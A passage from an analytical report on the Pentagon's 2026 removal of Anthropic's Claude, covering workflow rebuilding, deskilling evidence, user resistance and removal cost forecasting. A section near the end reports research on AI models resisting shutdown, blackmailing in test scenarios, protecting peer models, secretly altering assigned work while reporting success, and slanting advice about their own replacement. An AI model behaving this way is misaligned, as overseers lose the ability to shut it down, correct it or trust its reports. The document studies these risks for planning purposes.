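Testing still took months. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were undergoing tests as replacements on classified systems in early June, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). Testing moved at a similar pace for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service. ChatGPT joined its approved tools on August 31 after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise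 genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that xAI's Grok arrived the same day.

### Rebuilding the workflows

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to replace one model with another. The harder part was everything users had built around Claude. According to Reuters' sources, Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks, some of which call on the model) that developers had made with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

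A good replacement for Claude can still cause trouble. In a hypothetical workflow, an analyst has Claude read 200 reports each morning and list every vehicle sighting with a time and a location. A second program puts the list on a map. The new model finds the same vehicles but writes "around 4 a.m." where Claude wrote "04:00", and the mapping program skips any line it can't read. The map now shows fewer vehicles than the reports describe, with no error message.

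To catch this, somebody has to run both models on the same old reports and compare the maps, a small version of the parallel running that agencies use for payroll. One comparison might take an hour, but a headquarters with hundreds of workflows would need hundreds of comparisons. It would first have to find the workflows, including any that analysts had made for personal use and never mentioned.

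Some differences between Claude's output and the new model's would be harder to resolve than how each writes the time. If Claude had flagged a truck as suspicious and the new model did not, the analyst would have to decide which was right.

Keeping Maven running did not require programmers to replace the software that Claude had written. The Air Force laboratory's instructions covered "products or services provided by Anthropic", which did not clearly include or exclude code that a Pentagon employee produced with Anthropic's tool. This ambiguity mattered little in a dispute over contract terms, but it would matter a great deal if the military suspected the AI of planting something in the code.

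Users also had to learn what kinds of mistakes a new model made. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), worried that it would increase for a while. Staff who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers to double-check, but with a new model they might keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new ones. Kahn thought the heaviest users would lose the most because their workflows were the most customized.

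### Reluctance and the war

Many of the people who had to remove Claude did not want to. One IT contractor told Reuters that career technology staff hated the decision because they had only just persuaded military users to accept AI. The contractor also said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Both sources were anonymous and liked Claude, so their view of its rivals deserves some caution. But an official critical of Anthropic had made a similar point in February. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes the official as saying that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work.

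Staff also had reason to doubt that the ban would last. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency was going slowly because it expected a settlement. That expectation was reasonable in March, because the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close". The legal fight was still going in late October, when 17 former officials urged the appeals court to reconsider its decision (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

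Contractors therefore had to choose between moving completely to another model and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The second option keeps a fallback but requires maintaining two sets of workflows and leaving some old connections in place. A firm that expected the ban to end in a few months might sensibly do only the minimum removal required.

Some work went back to people or conventional software rather than to either model, a change known as reversion. One official told Reuters that staff were searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful and said staff were complying because nobody wanted to lose a career over it. No public figures show how much work reverted or how much slower it became.

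The war with Iran complicated the removal. Hegseth announced the ban on the eve of the fighting, and the military kept using Claude during it. The March memo called Anthropic's AI an unacceptable risk while commanders were relying on it to help find targets. Officials may never have thought Claude itself was very dangerous, or they may have believed it was a risk but decided that losing it in the first weeks of a war would be worse. A military that discovered during a war that its AI was misaligned would also have to choose between keeping it and losing it mid-war, with much more at stake.

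### Conflicting accounts of the finish

Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the most detailed progress report on September 10. He told reporters that "about 90%" had moved, that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would be finished by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had led the failed talks with Anthropic, so he had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could manage without it. The 90% is also hard to interpret, since it could refer to systems, users or the amount of work. The last 10% probably included some of the hardest cases, because units usually move the easy ones first.

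Sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven in late September, at least two weeks after Michael had described that part of the work as long finished.

Both accounts could be partly right. The Marine Corps had stopped using Claude in Maven by March, so different users of the system moved at different times. Palantir could have made another model the default by summer while a few units kept old workflows that still used Claude. Michael might then have considered the removal from Maven complete, while the BBC's sources still saw Claude on their screens. If Tech Times was right that replacements were still in testing on June 8, "months ago" probably meant about three months at most.

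Sankar said on television on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. Palantir had supplied Claude to the Pentagon through Maven and had to carry out much of the switch, so Sankar had good information. He also had a strong commercial reason to say the switch went smoothly, since he said in the same interview that customers' ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's growth.

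The claim of no impact is hard to reconcile with staff going back to Excel and developers losing their tools. Sankar may have meant only that no operation failed, and that could be true. Outsiders can't check, because a missed target or a late report in a classified operation would not normally become public. They had the same difficulty in the 2000 dispute over the spy-satellite ground station.

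Michael went further and said the transition had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. This contradicts what the contractor told Reuters about Grok, but the two were not necessarily judging the same versions. AI companies release new models every few months, and the rivals that an official called "just behind" in February may well have caught up by September. If so, the six-month phase-out made Claude easier to replace, which would not happen with older software such as a COBOL program.

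The October 5 statement probably had at least one exception too. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports in April said the agency had begun deploying the model, and it had a waiver available by June. Unless the agency stopped using Mythos before October, the Pentagon had ended only its general use of Anthropic's products.

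### Why this was a favorable case

The Pentagon mostly replaced one AI model with another, and it had several advantages that a military might lack in a different removal.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted another vendor. Trump also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, so it had a reason to cooperate even after the relationship broke down.

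Anthropic also could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems, according to evidence the company gave in the California case. The models were static, so they could not change on their own either. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence, and the judge treated these facts as undisputed, although Michael had warned in a March memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during operations. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude running until each replacement was ready and compare the two for as long as it liked.

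The government also conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms and conduct. Staff could therefore keep relying on Claude's summaries throughout the phase-out, and they did not have to treat its past work as suspect. They also did not have to search their networks for anything it might have left behind, the way agencies did after the SolarWinds intrusion.

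None of this tested how the military would cope without any AI. The closest evidence is that staff went back to Excel for a few tasks, which is too little to show whether a headquarters could have worked that way for months. The Pentagon had also used Claude Gov for less than a year when the ban began, so staff had little time to forget older methods. If Claude had been acting as an agent with access to supply or command systems, the Pentagon would have had to replace the work it did there as well as its summaries.

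### The June memorandum

In June 2026 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a six-page policy on AI in national security. Several former officials thought it was a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon project that became Maven, told Breaking Defense there was "no other interpretation" (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

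The memorandum directs agencies to use several AI vendors so they don't depend on one. Vendors need the government's approval to shut down an AI it is using. Agencies must end their contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses the company's AI, but they can seek a waiver for pressing needs. The waiver would cover the National Security Agency's use of Mythos.

Michael agreed with the first of these ideas and called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. If a sole supplier fell behind its competitors, he said, troops would be left with a second-rate tool. By October, according to Sankar, people building AI applications for the Pentagon could choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

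Having several models available makes removing one easier only if staff have tried their work on more than one. Suppose a headquarters has access to four models but built all its workflows for ChatGPT. If it had to drop ChatGPT, it would avoid months of security approval for a replacement, but it would still have to rebuild and test every workflow. To have a working fallback, someone would have to run the important workflows on a second model regularly and fix whatever broke. This costs money every month but helps only in an emergency, so it would be easy to cut from a budget.

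The rule against shutdowns is meant to stop a supplier from withdrawing its product in the middle of an operation, but in 2026 it was the government that ended the relationship. The memorandum also requires agencies to drop any vendor that restricts use. This may make sudden removals more common, which gives the Pentagon another reason to keep alternatives ready.

How much of this happens will depend on individual contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in federal procurement at George Washington University, said the administration would have to apply the policy company by company, and she was waiting to see the wording that would let it drop contractors and subcontractors more easily. Many of the hidden uses of Claude were probably in subcontractors' software. If contracts had required every supplier to list the AI models in its products, the Air Force laboratory's contractors would already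 have had much of the inventory they were asked for.

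## How removing an AI differs from retiring a program

The Pentagon removed Claude in about seven months, while the IRS spent about nine years converting two programs. The Pentagon's removal was faster partly because another AI model can often take over a task with few changes. But an AI writes code, labels data and influences decisions, and the results stay in use after its removal. If the AI is misaligned, the people removing it may also be relying on records it produced.

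### Why models are easy to replace

Programmers replacing the IRS's taxpayer file had to work out its rules from assembly code, whereas instructions to an AI are usually in ordinary language. For example, an analyst might ask it to list every vehicle in a set of reports, with times and places. A new colleague could understand that request without training, and a different model could attempt it immediately.

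Several companies also sell models that can do similar work, such as summarizing a report or writing a program, while nobody sells a substitute for the IRS's file. Scientific American estimated that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, not counting security approval or retraining.

Replacing a model is easiest if the organization uses a gateway, a program that carries every request from its software to the model. Suppose 300 applications at a headquarters use one gateway. An administrator can move all of them to a new model by changing one setting, or move 5% as a trial and compare the answers. The gateway's logs also show which applications use the model, so the headquarters starts with a better inventory than the Pentagon had before Y2K. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) made a similar recommendation for an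 earlier generation of AI, advising engineers to put a common interface around ready-made packages so the packages would be easier to change later.

A gateway shows only the requests that pass through it, so it misses a model inside a contractor's product and can't show what people did with the answers. Staff also often reword plain-English instructions until one model gives the answers they want, but another model may respond differently to the same words. This is one reason workflows like Maven's may need rebuilding.

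### What a model leaves behind

Software that an AI wrote keeps running after the AI is removed. The settings it chose, such as firewall rules and backup schedules, also stay in effect, and people rarely look at them until something breaks. Forgotten code can be expensive. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. People wrote that code, but an organization could lose track of an AI's code just as easily, especially if nobody read it closely when it was written. A replacement model can read the code and explain what it does, so code left by an AI should be easier to deal with than undocumented COBOL was in the 1990s.

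Labels are harder to clean up. Suppose an AI has labeled 3 million satellite images of vehicles as military or civilian. If it got 2% of them wrong, the database contains 60,000 false labels that look like the true ones. A better model could redo the work, but staff would first need to know which labels came from the old model and which came from people. Sculley and colleagues recommended that predictions carry information about the model that produced them, but few offices would think to do this before they needed it.

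Organizations also train smaller, cheaper models on a larger model's answers. The smaller model can learn the larger one's mistakes and will keep making them after the larger one is removed. An order that names only the larger model might not cover the smaller one, much as the Kaspersky order did not cover the company's code inside other products. Engineers sometimes build a second model that adjusts the first model's output for a slightly different task. Sculley and colleagues call a series of these a correction cascade. Removing the first model leaves every later one without its input.

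An AI agent needs logins, perhaps to read email, change stock records or run programs. Ending the contract for the model does not cancel those logins, and the agent may have set up more accounts or scheduled tasks while doing its job. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers are giving agents more tools and permissions to make decisions without human input. Cleanup is much easier if each agent has its own login. If an agent uses an employee's login, staff can't cancel it without locking out the employee, and the logs won't show which of them made a change.

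The AI's advice can also remain in use after the AI is removed. For example, a planner might ask how much fuel to keep at a base, approve the AI's recommendation of 40 days' supply, and file only the number and a signature. Two years later, nobody can say whether the 40 days allowed for winter storms. The figure is like the unexplained $85 in the pension program, except that there may never have been a human reason for it. Saving the AI's written reasoning with each decision would help, but Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

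### Hidden users of a model's output

Sculley and colleagues at Google used the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. In 2015, the typical model made predictions, such as which products a customer might click on, and saved them where other programs could read them.

Suppose an Army maintenance office has a model that scores each truck's risk of breaking down. The scores go into a shared file. The parts office starts using the file to order engines, and a transport planner uses it to pick trucks for convoys. Neither tells the maintenance office. When that office removes the model, the file stops changing, and the parts office goes on ordering engines from last month's scores without seeing an error message.

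A more accurate replacement could also cause trouble. If the old scores were always ten points too high, the parts office may have learned to subtract ten. It would then subtract ten from the new model's correct scores and order too few engines. Sculley and colleagues describe the same problem between two models, where correcting one disrupts another that had adapted to its errors.

The model can also create a feedback loop. Mechanics service the trucks with high scores early, so those trucks break down less often and look more reliable in next year's data. Once the model is gone, mechanics will choose different trucks, and the old records will be less useful for predicting breakdowns.

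The remedy in 2015 was to restrict access to the output, so that anyone who wanted it had to ask. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists undeclared consumers as a technical debt, meaning a shortcut that makes later changes harder. Language models have probably made hidden use more common, because people can use their output without a program to read it. An analyst can paste an AI's summary into a weekly briefing, and a general's staff can copy one line of it into a plan, without any log connecting the plan to the model.

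### Whether people lose the skill

People can take work back from an AI only if they can still do it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that began using AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software arrived, they used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance,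 the true fall could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study has serious limits. The two groups of patients differed somewhat, and it is unclear how the later patients came to be examined without AI. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors might have shifted their attention to other parts of the job rather than simply become worse. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

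A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
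| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counts as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | Not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI again | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

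The Norwegian trial is the closer match to a removal, because its doctors had stopped using the AI altogether. The Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, so on days without it they may have been out of the habit of searching for themselves. But the Norwegian trial was small, and three of its less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Its results for experienced doctors are also consistent with a modest decline, though probably not one as large as the Polish study suggests.

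There is little other evidence. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved doctors' later work, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

Skill loss within a few months therefore looks possible but unproven, and none of these studies shows what happens after several years. The doctors also kept doing the whole examination by hand. An analyst who lets an AI read all the incoming reports gets much less practice than they did, so the Norwegian result should not reassure a military much. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling regular work with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it.

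### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users objected, and some described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. OpenAI brought it back for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw the model that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Users protested again under the hashtag #keep4o.

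*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found two main reasons why people protested the removal of GPT-4o. Some had built the model into their work and saw its removal as a loss of productivity. Others were attached to it and grieved. The study also found that taking away users' choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a protest about fairness.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme. About 30% were about users' experiences of GPT-4o or their opinions of OpenAI's conduct, and almost 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. Another theme covered practical matters such as the notice period and whether the replacement was ready. Because the posts come from campaigners, they show why users objected but can't be used to estimate how many users did.

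OpenAI backed down when users objected to its first withdrawal of GPT-4o, even though it controlled the service completely and already had a successor running. A military can give its users orders, but orders don't end resistance, as Pentagon staff showed by "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude. Early notice and a choice of replacements would probably reduce resistance, but a military that suspected its AI of working against it might be unable to offer either. Some users might also refuse to believe the accusation, particularly if the AI had always helped them. One researcher quoted in the debate over GPT-4o warned that a model tuned to users' emotions could influence them to oppose its removal.

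### Substitution and reversion

A substitution removes an AI model and gives its tasks to another model. OpenAI's change was a substitution, and so was most of the Pentagon's removal of Claude. Reversion, which gives the tasks to people or conventional software, usually takes far more labor.

Suppose an intelligence office uses an AI to sort 10,000 intercepted messages a day. For a substitution, staff could test a new model on last month's messages and switch once they were satisfied. For a reversion, the office would need 21 readers every day, assuming each read one message a minute for eight hours. Keyword software could cut the pile to 1,000 messages, which three people could read, but it would filter out any message that used unexpected words. The office would have to find the 21 readers or accept that risk. Canada's experience with Phoenix suggests that finding experienced staff after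 letting them go can be very hard.

An organization might replace an AI partly with a new model and partly with people, by having the new model write routine summaries and returning to human readers only for the messages that could lead to an attack.

Substitution will not help if the new model has the same fault as the old one. If an enemy painted its trucks in a pattern that one model took for civilian, another supplier's model trained on similar images might make the same mistake. Staff would have changed suppliers and retested hundreds of workflows without fixing the error. Before switching, they should therefore test the new model on the cases the old one got wrong and on new cases of the same kind. If every available model fails, reversion is the only safe choice for that task until someone fixes the fault. The June 2026 memorandum's rule about using several vendors protects agencies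 if they lose one supplier, but not if all the suppliers' models share a fault.

### When the AI may be misaligned

Unlike a conventional program, a misaligned AI might act against its own removal. Google DeepMind added that risk to its safety framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

Much of the argument concerns the experiments in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), which included more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a simple task, and some did so in up to 97% of trials even after an explicit instruction not to. Results varied widely between models, and small changes in the wording and position of the instruction had large effects.

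Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes models' resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions. When researchers told three models explicitly that shutting down mattered more than finishing the task, all three complied in every trial (1,000 for one model and 500 for each of the others), even when the researchers added that a newer model would replace them. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation and warned that resistance might return in a different setting.

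The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks rather than a wish to survive, so the two groups disagree mainly about how reliably clear instructions solve the problem. Google DeepMind's wording worked every time, but Schlatter and colleagues' clarifications did not work on every model.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that these experiments provide little evidence about catastrophic risk. They used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and Thorstad argues that the resistance came largely from one model, Grok 4. Those are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the experiments, but someone planning to remove an AI from a supply network still needs to know whether it might obstruct the work at all. An AI ordered to keep supplies moving could obstruct its removal without any wish to survive, if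 nobody had made clear that the removal took priority.

In more dramatic fictional scenarios, Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes turned to blackmail or other harmful acts. The researchers thought this similarity pointed to a general risk rather than one company's methods, Fortune (2025) reported, but they acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, from six developers, acted to protect themselves or another model without being told to.

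Google DeepMind's researchers questioned tests of this general kind. They found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Song, whose team ran the peer-preservation study, replied that its prompts contained no such language. Emphasis on the goal therefore can't explain all of the results, though the scenarios were still artificial.

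Newer results are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the company's test, while one earlier model did so up to 96% of the time. The improvement seems to be partly real and partly a product of training for the test. A longer version of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), explains that training on similar scenarios lowered the blackmail rate without making models better behaved in unfamiliar ones. Broader training, such as practice in giving advice about ethical problems, carried over better. Models may also behave well because they recognize a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

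None of this shows that current models generally try to avoid being switched off, but the tests are too narrow to guarantee that a particular model with access to a particular network would never try. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out every case in which Claude might take catastrophic action on its own. If a military had specific evidence that its AI was misaligned, good average results for similar models would be little reassurance.

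The immediate consequence would be that staff could no longer trust what the AI told them. Many organizations would want an AI's help with a removal because it can list connections and read old code quickly. But if the AI left one login out of its inventory, the list would still look complete. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed its assigned work in 11 of 20 runs while presenting it as legitimate. Another model did something similar once, and the other ten never did. The researchers were deliberately trying to find bad behavior, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But the results do show that an AI's report of success doesn't prove it did the work.

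A military AI's advice about whether to replace it would also be suspect. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to judge 1,000 proposed upgrades twice with the same figures, once in the role of the current system and once as its replacement. In more than 40% of cases, 13 of the models recommended keeping the current system when they played that role and replacing it when they played the replacement. The bias persisted even when keeping the old system created a security risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this only 3.5% of the time, so the choice of model matters. Some models may have been arguing for the side they were given, but an official who asked one for advice would get the same slanted answer either way.

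Checking the AI's past work would also become harder. Staff could normally recheck a random 1,000 of the 3 million labelled images. If 2% of all the labels were wrong, they would find about 20 mistakes and could roughly estimate the overall error rate. But if a misaligned AI had falsified just 30 labels, for the vehicles that mattered most, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. Staff would have to individually recheck the most important images and the code that controls access or weapons.

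Like agencies evicting intruders, the people removing an AI would need evidence that it had no way to alter, such as gateway logs on a separate machine, backups from before its arrival and interviews with its users. A second AI could help compare this evidence, but the peer-preservation results are a reason to have people check some of its work. Those people would have to go through a huge number of records without the tool they had come to rely on for that job.

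## Estimating the time and cost of removing an AI

A military could switch an AI off in an afternoon, spend a year finding other ways to do its work, and still be checking its old records a year after that. Experts' estimates of how long a removal takes may differ widely because they count different stages. Rough calculations suggest that a military would need about four to nine months to replace an assistant that staff use on a single platform. It might need one to four years to replace agents that have their own logins and have written software. If those agents were misaligned and the staff who once did the work had left, restoring everything could take more than six years.

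### Disconnecting, restoring and verifying

Disconnection time runs from the order until the AI can no longer receive data or act on the network, and it can be very short. Several civilian agencies, including the State Department, said they stopped using Anthropic's products on the Monday after Trump's Friday order, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). Disconnecting an AI agent would take longer because staff would also have to cancel its logins and scheduled tasks, but they could probably do that within days if they knew where to find them.

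Restoration time runs from the order until people or other software can do the AI's work well enough. It has three parts:

restoration time = inventory + slowest chain of replacement, testing and approval + retraining

For example, a headquarters might need two months to list everything that depends on its AI. A new model for summarizing reports then takes four months to install, test and approve, while new fuel-planning software takes seven. Different teams can do these jobs at the same time, so together they take seven months. Training staff takes another month, which makes ten in total. Putting more people on the summaries would not shorten the total. The formula slightly overestimates the time, because teams could start replacing the obvious functions before the inventory was complete.

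In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products the military was using in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American's estimate of minutes covers only swapping the models, which is a small part of removing an AI.

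Verification time lasts until staff have checked the AI's accounts, code and data well enough for commanders to accept the remaining risk. It is the hardest of the three to estimate because it has no fixed endpoint. Agencies could switch off SolarWinds' Orion in a day, but removing the intruders took months.

The capability gap is the restoration time left when the AI stops running, so there is no gap if the AI runs until staff have replaced it. The Pentagon planned to stop using Claude 181 days after Trump's order and took 220. If Claude had stopped working on day 181, the last users to switch would have faced a gap of up to 39 days. If Anthropic had been able to cut them off on the first day, and had done so, the gap could have lasted all 220. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* reports that, before the ban, people familiar with the dispute thought it could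 be three months or longer before the military again had such a powerful tool on its classified networks.

A military that thought its AI was misaligned would want to switch it off first, so the gap in service would last for the full restoration time. The gap would be longer if staff had to verify part of the network before using it again.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Planners who estimate each part of a project and add up the results tend to leave out problems they haven't thought of. Reference class forecasting instead starts from how similar projects turned out.

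Suppose a team expects a removal to take six months. It finds ten similar projects and divides the actual length of each by its planned length. The ratios, in order, are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10. A commander who wants about an 80% chance of meeting the date would use the eighth ratio, 2, and plan for 12 months. The team can do this without knowing why the earlier projects ran late, but it needs projects that resemble its own, and for a military AI the only close match is the removal of Claude.

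IT projects in general are a much larger reference class. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate (2.1 times for public bodies and 1.4 times for private companies).

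A fairly small number of very large overruns explains the difference between the median and the mean. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) specify in *Author's clarification* that 1,870 of the projects cost more than planned and that 495 cost more than twice the planned amount. Those 495 are 26.5% of the projects with overruns but only about 11% of all the projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve on which extreme results are far more common than on a bell curve, to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate. On this curve, the chance that such a project costs more than x times its estimate is (x/2)^−1.3. About 12% of these projects, or a little over 1% of all projects, would therefore cost more than ten times their estimate. The average project that exceeds twice its estimate would cost almost nine times its estimate. Actual overruns beyond ten times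 the estimate were even worse than the curve predicts. The worst was on a small job that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Averages are unreliable when a few projects go this badly, because adding one more to the sample can change them a lot. Flyvbjerg and Budzier, in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found that one in six projects was an extreme case, with an average cost overrun of 200%. Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, summarizes research in which 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over budget, by an average of 453%. The two sources roughly agree on how common bad overruns are but differ on their average size.

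Delays may be less extreme than cost overruns. The worst projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's study ran almost 70% over schedule, about a third of their percentage cost overrun. That makes sense if managers respond to trouble by adding staff. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that delays also followed a power law in the projects that recorded them.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme cases may come from connections between components. In their computer simulation, problems in one component spread to others that depended on it and caused large overruns. If they are right, an AI with hundreds of dependents is more likely to become an extreme case than a program that works alone.

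The sample differs from the removal of a military AI in scale and purpose. The median project had an estimated cost of only $700,000, and most of the projects were presumably meant to introduce a system rather than remove one. The researchers also left out cancelled projects and suspected that companies willing to share their records managed projects better than most, which suggests that the true record is worse. According to the Defense Department's own figures, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, only 35% of its IT projects were within budget in fiscal year 2020, compared with 60% of the sample.

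### Planned and actual times

Military and government cases are fewer but more relevant. The planned time for removing Claude is six months, the phase-out period in Trump's order, which Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported.

| Case | Planned time | Actual time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Year 2000 repairs, from August 1998 | 16 months | 16 months | All but six mission-critical systems ready; most old systems kept |
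| GCSS-Army rollout | 4 years 10 months | 5 years 1 month | Finished |
| Claude removal | 181 days | 220 days | Finished, with at least one probable exception |
| GCCS replacing WWMCCS | About 2 years | About 3 years | Finished, with some work left for later |
| MOCAS II | About 3 years | 6 years | Abandoned |
| DIMHRS | About 5 years | About 12 years | Cancelled |
| ECSS | Unclear | About 8 years | Cancelled |
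| Air operations software, Increment 10.2 | Unclear | About 11 years | Cancelled |
| IRS taxpayer file, selected functions | About 5 years | 17 years so far | Core engine works; file unfinished |
| Repairs to Phoenix | 3 years | 9 years so far | Still in use; replacement chosen |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment, after full funding | About 1 year | Past the deadline | 42% of projects complete in June 2026 |
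| Replacing Horizon | Unclear | More than 10 years so far | Still in use |

The four projects at the top finished within about one and a half times the planned period. Most of the others took at least twice as long as planned, never finished, or both. Planners should therefore worry more about never finishing than about finishing a few months late.

Four of the 12 projects were finished, which is close to the three out of ten that GAO found among critical modernizations, but neither group is a random sample. Several of these cases are well known because they failed. The measured duration also depends on the starting date chosen. GCSS-Army appears to have been on schedule partly because the count begins with the rollout, after the Army had spent six years on field trials.

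In all four finished projects, staff could easily tell when the work was done. A repaired program handled the year 2000 correctly, GCCS could do what WWMCCS did, and another model could do Claude's job. The Army replaced one old supply system at a time. A military that took the removal of an AI as a chance to redesign its whole logistics network would lose that advantage.

### How many dependents the inventory missed

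A military can't restore service to anything that depends on the AI if it doesn't know about it, but it can estimate how many dependencies it has missed by doing the inventory twice and comparing the lists. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. Software engineers use it to decide whether to keep looking for defects in a document, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014).

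Suppose one team finds 400 dependents and another, working separately, finds 300. When they compare lists, 240 dependents appear on both. The team with the shorter list has therefore found 240 of the other team's 400, or 60%. If it found the same share of all dependents, then its 300 are 60% of the total:

400 × 300 / 240 = 500

Together the lists contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different dependents, so about 40 of the estimated 500 remain unfound. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere between about 480 and 520, leaving 20 to 60 unfound.

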